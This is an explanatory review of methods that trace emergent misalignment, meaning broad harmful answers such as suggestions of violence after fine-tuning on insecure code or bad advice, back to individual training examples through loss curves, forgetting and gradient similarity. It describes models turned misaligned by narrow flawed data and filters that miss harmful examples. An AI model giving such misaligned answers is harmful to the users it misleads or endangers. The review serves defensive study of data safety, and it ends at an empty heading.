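# Using per-example learning dynamics to find the fine-tuning data behind broad misalignment

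## Emergent misalignment and the search for the examples behind it

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after it is fine-tuned (trained further) on a small, specialised dataset with some narrow flaw. For example, a model fine-tuned only on insecure code may suggest violence when someone asks how to make money quickly. Fine-tuning on bad advice about health, cars or careers has a similar effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) attaches two conditions to the term. The harmful answers must fall outside the subject of the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice does not meet this condition if it only gives more bad medical advice. The harmful answers must also not result from a loss of competence.

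A developer who finds such behaviour will want to know which training examples caused it. Records of the training run may help, because they show which examples the model fits early or late, which it later stops fitting, and which groups it improves on together. Such records have helped catch wrong labels and openly unsafe text. Broad misalignment is harder to trace to particular examples because it appears on prompts that the training data never contained.

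### How fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example is a prompt and the response the model should learn to give. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) of that response. The example's loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so it is low when the model already assigns the response a high probability. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each adjustable weight. A training step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient, which is usually averaged over a small batch of examples. The learning rate, η, sets the distance. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and an example's loss at successive checkpoints forms its loss curve.

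Many of the experiments use a less compute-intensive variant of fine-tuning that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them, which cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The choice of method can determine whether there is much misalignment to explain. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and by training all the weights. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% of the time when all the weights were trained. Whether an example is responsible for misalignment therefore depends on how the model is trained on it.

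### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment and released their paper in February 2025; a later version appeared in Nature. Their dataset pairs 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code with answers that contain a security hole, such as an opening for SQL injection, without warning the user. No example states bad intent in its wording. According to the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the Nature version, they searched the data for security-related keywords, removed comments and inspected variable names. The word "payload" remained in five places, inside ordinary function calls.

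After fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on this data, the team asked it free-form questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and on coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The rate varies widely across models. Drake and Eberstadt cite about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. When they reran the Qwen recipe themselves, 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned.

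*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that are central to the argument. The "secure" control answers the same requests with safe code. The "educational" control keeps the same vulnerable code but changes the requests, so that the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class. Neither control made GPT-4o broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

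The educational control matters most for finding the examples that cause misalignment. Its responses are identical to those in the harmful dataset, so the code alone cannot explain the difference in misalignment, which must come from the pairing of request and response. A filter that examined only the responses could not tell the two datasets apart. Loss and gradient also depend on the prompt, so they could differ between the two.

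Later work has shown that this control is less reliable than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a classroom framing like that of the training prompts. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero under the same framing, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%. In Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the educational data did not produce less misalignment than the insecure code. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and models trained on the educational version gave 4.5 to 8.0%. The educational examples can therefore be called harmless only for some models and prompts.

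The measurement also drew criticism. One of Nature's referees thought the question sets were too small and wanted the judge checked against other judges and against people. The authors replied that the judge's ratings broadly agreed with their own, and that the existence of the effect mattered more than its exact size. That is a fair defence of the discovery, but exact size matters in the search for responsible examples, where the whole result may be a change of a few percentage points from removing part of the data. Domingues and colleagues point out that reported rates shift with the questions, the judge and the cut-offs, and that two models with the same rate can misbehave in quite different ways. Comparisons are therefore safest within a single study that keeps the questions, judge and cut-offs fixed.

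### Three tasks that call for different evidence

"Finding the harmful data" can mean several things, and a method may succeed at one and fail at the others.

Researchers who build a dataset by mixing harmful and harmless examples know which are which, so they can test how well a score separates them. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) pooled the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples and scored each by how closely its gradient aligned with the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers. The AUC was 0.865 with a Mistral model and 0.604 with a Qwen model. The Qwen scores therefore ranked the insecure example higher in about 60% of pairs, which is better than chance but a poor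 basis for deleting examples. The AUC also averages over the whole ranking, so it doesn't show how many of the thousand highest-scoring examples are harmful.

When every example in the dataset is bad, the aim is to rank the examples by how much each adds to broad misalignment. AUC can't evaluate this ranking because all the labels are the same. Testing whether the ranking reflects cause requires removing the flagged examples (or keeping only those), retraining from the same starting model, and measuring how the misalignment rate changes. A fair test also includes a comparison run with an equal number of examples removed at random, since a smaller dataset means less training, and repeats each run with different random seeds. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on bad career advice, with twelve runs per condition. The full dataset gave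 a misalignment rate of about 45%, and removing a random fifth hardly changed it. The rate fell to about 40% when the fifth with the highest estimated influence was removed, and rose to almost 55% when the fifth with the lowest was removed. This suggests that the ranking captures some causal influence, but the model stayed badly misaligned whichever fifth was removed, and a test on groups of this size cannot confirm the score of any single example.

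A high AUC does not guarantee a good result on retraining. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, separated the two with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for an influence estimate. But filtering by the influence estimate changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. This is probably because bad examples differ in how much damage they do, and a classifier can identify them almost perfectly without measuring that damage.

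Predicting whether a whole dataset will cause broad misalignment is a separate problem. Each dataset supplies only one data point, however many examples it holds, so convincing evidence would require forecasts for many datasets, including harmless ones, recorded before anyone measured the outcomes. Counting harmful examples is not enough to make these forecasts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment at a share of 25%, whereas insecure code needed 75%. A detector could therefore find every insecure example in a dataset, and a model fine-tuned on that dataset could still pass the standard test for misalignment.

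But a model may pass that test and still give misaligned answers to other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as a Python string. Any forecast about a dataset therefore has to specify which prompts it applies to.

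### What one training step does to another example

The link between a training example and an answer to some unrelated question comes down to a short formula. Write L_i for the loss on example i and g_i for its gradient. A plain gradient step on example j changes the weights by −η g_j. If the step is small, the loss on i changes by approximately

ΔL_i ≈ −η g_i·g_j

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and training on j lowers the loss on i. When they oppose each other, training on j raises it.

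In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) turned this into TracIn, a method that adds up the product over every step that used example j. Their practical version uses only a few saved checkpoints, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns may reduce accuracy. The formula also leaves out an error that shrinks with the square of the step size, and *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) derives an explicit bound on it. Garima and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978. Language models are far larger, and they are commonly fine-tuned with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient. The formula needs adjusting when Adam is used.

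When i equals j, training on the example lowers its own loss by about η times the squared length of its gradient. The loss curve of j reflects this effect and the effects of training on all the other examples. If i is instead a misaligned answer to a question outside the dataset, the product g_i·g_j indicates whether training on j makes that answer more likely, but the loss curve of j does not include this product.

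Two training examples can have the same loss curve over a training step but opposite effects on misalignment, as a toy case with two weights shows. Let training example A have the gradient (3, 4), training example B the gradient (−3, 4), and a misaligned answer the gradient (1, 0). A step on the average of A and B lowers the loss of each by 16η. But a step on A alone lowers the loss of the misaligned answer by 3η, which pushes the model towards misalignment, while a step on B alone raises that loss by 3η.

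*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that in real fine-tuning runs, misalignment mostly rises as the training loss falls. This trend over a whole run doesn't show how individual examples rank. Misalignment also varies with the question asked. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that answers after training tend to be more misaligned when the question is closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and misalignment was −0.73.

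Nadaf adapted the formula to Adam and applied it to the insecure-code data, measuring how strongly the first training step favours misaligned answers over aligned ones across 75 groups of prompts. The step on insecure code had a stronger effect than the step on its educational counterpart in 69% of the groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared. Harmless chat data had a stronger effect than either. A raw gradient product evidently picks up much that is unrelated to harm, and without a closely matched comparison it would have flagged the wrong data.

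### Four kinds of signal

Post hoc evaluation asks a trained model questions and grades the answers. This measures the behaviour directly but doesn't identify the training examples behind it. A trait direction is a direction in the model's activations, its internal numerical states, that tracks a trait such as malice. Wang and colleagues found that a "toxic persona" feature of this sort became more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. An influence score estimates how adding or removing one training example would change a chosen behaviour. Gradient similarity, which measures how close g_i and g_j are in direction, approximates this score with less computation. Learning dynamics are the changes in the model's fit to each training example over the run: when the model learns the example, whether it forgets it, and which other examples' fit changes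 along with it.

The last two are more closely related than they look. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) treats data attribution and forgetting as the same gradient interaction between examples, and some authors use "learning dynamics" for that interaction in general. A training example's loss curve is in effect a running total of these interactions between it and the rest of the training set. If examples that drive broad misalignment also interact with their neighbours in a distinctive way, their loss curves could reveal them, but this relationship doesn't guarantee that they interact distinctively.

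## Finding mislabelled examples from how they are learned

Researchers first used learning dynamics to find bad data in classification, where a model picks one label from a fixed list. People usually supply the labels, and they sometimes label a photo of a truck "ship" or a positive film review "negative". A large network can eventually learn almost every label it trains on, including the wrong ones, so its final accuracy on the training data doesn't reveal the errors, but tracking how it learns each example often does.

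### Scoring examples from a training run

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network loses what it has learned. Let acc_i(t) be 1 if the network gives example i its assigned label at step t, and 0 if it doesn't. A forgetting event occurs when

acc_i(t) = 1 and acc_i(t+1) = 0

Testing every example after every step would take too much computing, so the team tested an example only when it came up in a training batch. Their count of how often the network forgot each example is therefore a lower bound. They called an example unforgettable if the network learned it and never got it wrong again. Examples that the network never learned went to the top of the ranking, as if it had forgotten them infinitely often.

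Unforgettable examples made up 91.7% of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only 31.3% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The team then changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. The examples with the most forgetting events had changed labels, and none of the changed examples was unforgettable. The network forgot the same images much less when they kept their original labels, so the changed labels caused the extra forgetting, not the images themselves.

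A forgetting event records only right or wrong. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used the probability that the model gives to the assigned label. Write p_i(e) for that probability after epoch e, where an epoch is one pass through the training data and there are E epochs. Each example gets two scores:

confidence: μ_i = (1/E) Σ p_i(e)

variability: σ_i = √[ (1/E) Σ (p_i(e) − μ_i)² ]

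Plotting confidence against variability gives a dataset map. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability. Ambiguous examples have high variability, and hard-to-learn examples are low on both.

To test whether the hard-to-learn region contains labelling errors, the team flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences with two options each, and retrained the language model RoBERTa-large. The flipped examples moved towards low confidence. A simple classifier using only confidence separated flipped from unflipped examples without error, while one using only variability reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms) of 70%. The test was favourable because the team flipped only examples that had been easy to learn.

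The more useful check applied the classifier to the original labels. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two authors relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels, and judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of the unflagged ones. For SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. So the map finds real errors, though these percentages combine wrong labels with unclear questions.

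### A worked example

The table shows three invented examples from a two-label task. The model counts as right when it gives the assigned label a probability p above 0.5. The last column is the loss, −ln p, averaged over the five checkpoints.

| Example | Probability of assigned label at checkpoints 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Forgetting events | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |
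| Ambiguous | 0.30, 0.80, 0.20, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Mislabelled | 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.00 |

For the mislabelled example, the five probabilities add up to 1.00, so confidence is 0.20. The squared distances from 0.20 add up to 0.205. Dividing by five gives 0.041, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.20. The five losses are 2.30, 3.00, 2.30, 1.90 and 0.51, which average 2.00.

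Confidence and average loss both identify the mislabelled example. The forgetting count doesn't, because the model learns that example only at the last checkpoint and has no time to forget it. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in real data in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They gave 10% of examples wrong labels and tested how well various scores found them. Counting forgetting events gave an AUC of 0.580 on CIFAR-10 and 0.300 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A value below 0.5 means that the mislabelled examples tended to have fewer forgetting events than the correctly labelled ones. They suggest late learning as the explanation.

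The two teams trained for different lengths of time, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier one on CIFAR-10. Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, while Maini and colleagues stopped after 100 at most, and sooner if the network had fitted every label for five epochs. The count probably depends on how much training remains once the network starts to fit the wrong labels, which makes it a poor choice for a short fine-tuning run.

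### Forgetting on a second split

Maini and colleagues proposed a different test, based on when a network forgets an example. They randomly split a dataset into halves A and B, trained a network on A until it got every example right, and then continued training on B alone. The second-split forgetting time of an example in A is the earliest epoch of training on B from which the network consistently gets that example wrong. If the probability for the mislabelled example in the table dropped from 0.60 to 0.30 after one epoch on B and stayed below 0.5, its forgetting time would be 1. The network might never forget the easy example.

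On CIFAR-10, forgetting time found wrong labels with an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.740 for the epoch at which the network learned each example for good. Confidence averaged over ordinary training did slightly better on CIFAR-10, at 0.947, and on CIFAR-100 the number of epochs with a correct prediction scored 0.899 against 0.865 for forgetting time. These results contradict Maini and colleagues' description of their score as better than the alternatives on every dataset. Combining the ranks for learning and forgetting did better than either alone, with 0.958 on CIFAR-10 and 0.926 on CIFAR-100.

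Second-split forgetting is more useful for telling apart the reasons an example is hard. A network may be slow to learn an example because the label is wrong, because few other examples resemble it, or because the pattern is complicated. In the experiments, the network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, and it tended to retain complicated ones. Removing the examples that the network learned last reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number at random, since many of them were unusual but correctly labelled. When the labels were noisy, removing the examples that the network forgot first improved accuracy.

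The method also worked on text. The team fine-tuned the language model BERT on one half of a set of film-review sentences and then on the other. They list ten of the sentences that BERT forgot soonest, and all ten had wrong labels. One of them, "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", was labelled negative.

Second-split forgetting depends on the learning rate. With a very small rate, a large network can learn B without forgetting anything in A, and with a very large rate, the network may forget almost everything.

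### Why wrong labels stand out

The gradient formula ΔL_i ≈ −η g_i·g_j explains most of this. Photographs of trucks labelled "truck" share features, so their gradients point in broadly similar directions and a training step on one lowers the loss of the others. A truck labelled "ship" has a gradient that opposes theirs, so each step on a correctly labelled truck raises the mislabelled truck's loss. Steps on real ships do little to lower it, because ships look different. The network can fit the mislabelled photograph only by memorising details peculiar to it.

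A network usually memorises a wrong label late in training. Early on, the correctly labelled examples have large losses and gradients, and there are many more of them, so they dominate the updates. As the network fits them, their gradients shrink and the mislabelled example has more influence. When training moves to a second split that doesn't contain this example, that influence is gone. The correctly labelled trucks in the second split push the prediction back towards "truck", and the network forgets the wrong label.

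Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with many more weights than training examples. A mislabelled example has the same features as its group but the opposite label, so training on members of that group in the second split pushes the model away from the wrong label. A rare example has features that hardly overlap with anything in the second split, so updates barely change the model's prediction for it, and the model forgets it only slowly as random noise builds up in the weights. The proof assumes that the second split contains no wrong labels. The method still worked in their experiments with wrong labels in both splits, probably because random errors, such as labelling one truck a ship and the next a frog, don't consistently teach the network the same wrong label.

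### Contested examples under LoRA

Fine-tuning with LoRA instead of training all the weights can reverse the direction of an example's loss curve, as Steele (2026) found in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*.

The study uses sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled. If a fraction p_c of them chose label c, the disagreement is the entropy

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

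which is 0 when everyone agrees and about 1.10 when opinion splits evenly over three labels. Steele called an example clean if H was below 0.4 and contested if it was at least 0.7. A 70/25/5 split, for instance, gives 0.75. The model trained on the majority label, and Steele recorded each example's loss at 39 checkpoints over five epochs. The average of those 39 values is the area under the loss curve, the same quantity as the last column of the table above. It carries almost the same information as confidence in a dataset map: the two rank examples in nearly exact reverse order.

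Examples with more disagreement tended to have a larger area in all 25 combinations of model, dataset and training method. The rank correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.43, and 21 remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. For RoBERTa-base on SNLI, the correlation was 0.31 with rank-4 LoRA, 0.35 with rank-16 LoRA and 0.43 when all the weights were trained. Disagreement between people therefore explains some of the variation in learning order, but at most about 18%.

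The more surprising result concerns the change in loss from the first checkpoint to the last, shown here for SNLI.

| Model | Contested, rank-4 LoRA | Clean, rank-4 LoRA | Contested, all weights | Clean, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | +0.170 | −0.586 | −0.751 | −1.054 |
| BERT | +0.076 | −0.135 | −0.711 | −1.016 |
| DistilBERT | +0.058 | −0.335 | −0.547 | −0.983 |
| DeBERTa v3 | +0.019 | −0.048 | −0.047 | −0.751 |

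With LoRA, the models became worse at predicting the majority label of contested examples, even though those examples were in the training data. Training all the weights improved their predictions on both groups. Two Qwen models, which generate text like chatbots, also became worse on contested examples under LoRA, but Steele lacked the computing power to train all their weights.

Several controls rule out simple explanations. Sentence length made no difference to the correlation. The rise was 0.176 when training on the full spread of 100 opinions and 0.170 when training on the majority label, so unreliable majority labels don't seem to be the cause. Training all the weights produced much more confident predictions but no rise, so overconfidence doesn't explain the rise either.

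Steele attributes the rise to the low rank of the LoRA matrices, which may not leave room to fit both groups. That is plausible, but some of the rise could also come from the LoRA runs having learned less. Every run used the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, although LoRA often needs a higher one than full fine-tuning. The rank-4 RoBERTa models reached only 54 to 60% accuracy on held-out contested and uncontested pairs together, compared with 67 to 69% with full fine-tuning.

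The gradients are also puzzling. In the one run Steele checked, the combined gradients of clean and contested examples stayed closely aligned under LoRA, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80. By the first-order formula, training on the clean examples should have lowered the loss on the contested ones. But the examples with 100 labels were only about 6% of the training data. Most of each update came from 20,000 other sentence pairs, and the comparison did not include their alignment with the contested examples.

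Steele also gave random labels to 30% and then 60% of the clean examples. The average area rose from 0.719 to 0.726 and then 0.728, a statistically clear but small change, with a standardised effect size of 0.20. Under these LoRA settings, wrong labels barely changed the loss curves, whereas honest disagreement was enough to make them rise. Treating a rising curve as a sign of bad data would therefore flag many examples on which reasonable people differ.

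### How stable the order of learning is

A score is weak evidence about the data if it changes whenever training is repeated with a different random seed, which sets the initial weights, the order of the examples or both. Toneva and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.89 between the forgetting counts of two runs, and 0.98 between counts summed over five runs and counts summed over five others. Swayamdipta and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.75 for confidence and variability on WinoGrande. Maini and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 for second-split forgetting time but only 0.52 for the epoch of learning, so stability evidently depends on the statistic.

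*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to larger language models. It tracks the loss on individual tokens as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trains from scratch. A typical token's loss stays level, drops over a short stretch of training and levels off again. In the examples shown from three runs with different seeds, a given token's loss drops at about the same time in each run.

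They also tested whether models learn examples in a similar order when the training data changes. They trained two models on a synthetic task with ten levels of difficulty, one with all levels equally represented and the other with mostly easy examples. For each of the 5,955 test examples that both models learned, they counted how many other examples each model had learned earlier. The two counts had a correlation of 0.87. Agreement was weaker among examples learned late, and they concluded that learning time gives a coarse ordering rather than an exact rank. This is a problem for finding mislabelled examples, which tend to be learned late.

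*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found similar stability for whole domains of text. In models of 160 and 410 million parameters, the domains that contributed most and least at each stage of training stayed much the same across seeds, except in one run where learning failed. Because the result is about domains, it can't show that two runs would flag the same example.

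The 0.75 is the only one of these figures that comes from scoring single examples while fine-tuning a language model, and that model chose between two options. Stability could be quite different in a short fine-tuning run on written answers, so averaging over several runs is a sensible precaution, though it requires training the model several times.

### Where dataset maps become unreliable

*When is dataset cartography ineffective?* (Mandal, 2025) applied dataset maps to SQuAD, a task in which a model marks the answer to a question in a passage. Mandal divided the data into easy, ambiguous and hard thirds, then trained a small model, ELECTRA, on each of them and on a random third. The model trained on the random third did best on the ordinary test questions, with an F1 score of 82.7 against 80.3 to 81.6 for the others. On passages with a misleading sentence added, the model trained on the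 hard third did slightly better on one measure, and the other comparisons showed little benefit.

Mandal gives two reasons. The training dynamics on SQuAD varied much more than those on SNLI, which blurred the boundaries between the regions. The shortcuts in SQuAD are also subtler than those in SNLI, where a word like "not" often signals a contradiction. But each condition had only one run, and model size may also matter. Swayamdipta and colleagues used RoBERTa-large on a yes-or-no task made from the same SQuAD questions. Training on the ambiguous third of the data gave 83.9% on misleading passages, against 78.3% for a random third. They also noticed that weaker models produce less distinct regions. Neither comparison measures how well the maps find wrong labels, but a map with blurred regions is unlikely to find them reliably.

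Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) come closer to that question in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*. They removed low-confidence examples from three Russian text collections and retrained. This gave higher F1 scores than removing the same number of examples at random, by 0.002, 0.014 and 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1, but never beat training on all the data. Another method, which flags a label when models trained on the rest of the data disagree with it, did beat training on all the data for one collection, the smallest and probably noisiest of the three.

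In a collection of sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, most were acceptable. However, 1,160 of the 1,234 examples that the dataset map removed were labelled unacceptable. Some of those labels may well have been wrong, but an example can also have low confidence only because it belongs to a minority, which makes this result particularly relevant to harmful data.

The same caution applies to work on insecure code. *Smart Cuts* (Lan, Menzies and Xu, 2025) used dataset maps to choose training data for models that detect vulnerabilities. Avoiding candidates that resembled hard-to-learn examples improved one model's F1 score by 8% or 33% relative to standard selection, depending on the selection method. An example was "hard to learn" if the detector had difficulty predicting its label, "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". Hard-to-learn code is therefore not necessarily insecure, and every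 example may be easy to learn for a model trained to write insecure code.

### When the flawed examples form the pattern

In the tests with planted errors, the wrong labels were random and made up 1%, 10% or 20% of the data. In the insecure-code dataset, by contrast, every answer is flawed in much the same way, so training on one should generally help the model fit the next. The shared pattern that a network learns early therefore includes the flaw, and a search for outliers might instead return an answer that happens to be safe, or a request for an unusual program.

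Second-split forgetting has the same problem. If both halves of the dataset are insecure code, training on the second half reinforces what the model learned from the first. Using safe data as the second split would restore the conflict, as ForgetFilter does with openly unsafe text, but the result would then depend on the choice of safe data.

If the original model's earlier training taught it to prefer secure code, insecure answers would start with a higher loss than secure ones, which might help separate the two in a mixed dataset. But insecure code is common on the internet, so its starting loss may not be unusually high. In a dataset where every answer is insecure, differences in starting loss would also reflect program length or unfamiliar libraries, and they need not correspond to how much broad misalignment each example causes.

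Even if insecure answers were a minority of the data, they would differ from random wrong labels because learning one would help the model learn the others. They may behave more like the small or complicated groups in Maini and colleagues' experiments, which a network learns slowly but doesn't quickly forget. Each example's score could then look unremarkable while the group improved together, which is a reason to cluster loss curves as well as score them individually.

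## Finding unsafe examples from how fast they are forgotten

Further training on safe data can make a model forget harmful examples, even when those examples agree with one another. *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, posted December 2023, published at ICML 2024) introduced ForgetFilter, a filter based on this effect. The paper appeared fourteen months before the one on emergent misalignment. The models it tested are several generations old and the unsafe text is openly unsafe, but it remains the closest test of whether rapid forgetting can identify harmful training examples.

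### Learning unsafe text and losing it again

Zhao and colleagues were concerned that people fine-tune released models on their own data, some of which is unsafe. To imitate such data, they mixed biased, toxic and harmful text with ordinary tasks from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. They used Meta's LLaMA-7B (2023) and several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019).

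The models readily learned the unsafe text. When they were then trained on safe examples, they forgot some of everything they had just learned, but much more of the unsafe examples than the task examples. The smallest model showed no such gap. Perhaps it was too small to represent "toxic" as a feature that many examples share, in which case training on polite answers would not specifically undo the toxic ones.

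Opposing gradients probably explain the gap in larger models, as they do for wrong labels. Safe examples train the model to reply civilly where toxic examples trained it to insult, while questions about an encyclopedia passage have little to do with either. ForgetFilter measures how much worse the model reproduces an example after a fixed amount of safe training, whereas second-split forgetting records when a network starts to get an example wrong.

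### The forgetting rate and the filter

The forgetting rate of training example i is

r_i = s_i(before) − s_i(after)

where s_i scores how closely the model's own answer to the prompt matches the response in the training data, before and after the safe training. Zhao and colleagues used ROUGE-1 for s, which counts the single words that two texts share. A common version divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both texts, so identical texts score 1 and texts with no word in common score 0.

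ForgetFilter then works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the aligned model on the whole custom dataset.
2. Generate the copy's answer to every training prompt and compute s(before).
3. Train the copy further on a set of safe examples.
4. Generate the answers again, compute s(after), and subtract to get r.
5. Remove every training example whose r is above a threshold, such as 0.1.
6. Discard the copy and fine-tune the original aligned model on the examples that remain.

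The safe training in step 3 therefore serves only as a measurement. Any changes it makes to the copy's other abilities do not affect the final model.

Two invented examples show the threshold at work. The first is a harmless fact and the second an insult.

| | Harmless example | Toxic example |
|---|---|---|
| Training response | Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level | That was a stupid question and you are an idiot |
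| Answer before safe training | Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level | That was a stupid question you are an idiot |
| s(before) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Answer after safe training | Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level | That was a good question and here is an answer |
| s(after) | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Forgetting rate r | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Decision at 0.1 | Keep | Remove |

In the toxic example, the last answer and the training response have ten words each and share six, so s(after) is 12/20 = 0.60. The insult is gone, but the score is above one half because both texts contain "that", "was", "a", "question", "and" and "an". ROUGE-1 can also understate similarity. If the model had rephrased the harmless fact as "the boiling point of water is 100 °C", the filter would have counted it as forgotten.

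### How well the filter worked

Zhao and colleagues report F1 scores between 68.7 and 91.1 out of 100 for separating unsafe examples from task examples. If the filter misses one unsafe example for every harmless one it removes, it leaves 313 of every 1,000 unsafe examples in the data at an F1 of 68.7, and 89 at an F1 of 91.1.

They also compared the behaviour of the model trained on the filtered data with that of several alternatives. Replay mixes safe examples into the custom data. Moral self-correction doesn't change the training, but adds an instruction to the prompt to avoid biased or harmful answers. Sequential safety fine-tuning trains on the custom data, then on safe data, and keeps the resulting model.

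Toxicity was 75% lower with ForgetFilter than with no safety measure and 62% lower than with self-correction, so self-correction alone reduced toxicity by about a third. ForgetFilter also preserved performance on the ordinary tasks, while sequential safety fine-tuning reduced it. That loss would be expected if training on safe data makes a model forget some of its task data along with the unsafe text.

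The comparison with replay is less clear for bias than for toxicity. The results table gives replay a bias score of −0.41, but the text describes only a modest fall in bias. The minus sign may be a misprint.

The filter uses a lot of compute. It requires a full fine-tuning run and a safety run before it can score any example, and it generates an answer to every training prompt twice. The actual fine-tuning comes after that. A content classifier processes each example once and requires no training run.

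Some later filters use the model's internal representations. *DataShield* (2026) compares several methods on samples from Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions, by removing the 20% of examples that each method ranks as most dangerous and fine-tuning on the rest. The two methods based on representations kept models safer than the others, although some models fine-tuned on filtered data were still much less safe than the originals. Zhao and colleagues treated Alpaca as harmless task data, but fine-tuning on the unfiltered Alpaca sample severely weakened the safety of Qwen2.5, though it had no obvious effect on Llama 3. A filter like ForgetFilter could therefore separate toxic text from Alpaca perfectly and still keep examples that make some models less safe.

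### The safe data has to match the harm

The ForgetFilter paper's most important result may be in an appendix, which repeats the procedure with toxic text in the custom data and safe data that covers a different kind of harm. The models forgot the toxic examples by about 19% and the task examples by 20.6%. With safe data that covered the same kind of harm, they had forgotten the toxic examples by about 60%.

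Both mismatched averages are above the 0.1 threshold, so the filter would tend to discard useful task examples as well as toxic ones. Raising the threshold would not help, because the task examples had the slightly higher average. The forgetting rate evidently measures how much an example conflicts with whatever the model trains on next, so it identifies harmful examples only when the safe data conflicts specifically with them.

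Models forget safe examples just as easily when the later training is harmful. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) reverses the experiment by counting how often a model forgets each of its safety examples during harmful fine-tuning. The model consistently forgot some examples more often than others, and many of these were the same when the share of harmful data or the accompanying task changed. This is encouraging because it suggests that how easily an example is forgotten can be a fairly stable property of that example. But here the examples with high forgetting scores are the ones a developer most needs to protect.

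Repetitive data may also be easier to forget, whether or not it is harmful. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models to respond safely to the same harmful prompts with four sets of responses, ranging from one fixed refusal sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster in later training, even when the later data was just Alpaca. These results are for whole models, so they don't establish how single examples would score, but a set of near-identical insults might have a high forgetting rate partly because of the repetition. A control with equally repetitive harmless text would help separate the effect of repetition from that of harmfulness.

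### Erased behaviour that comes back

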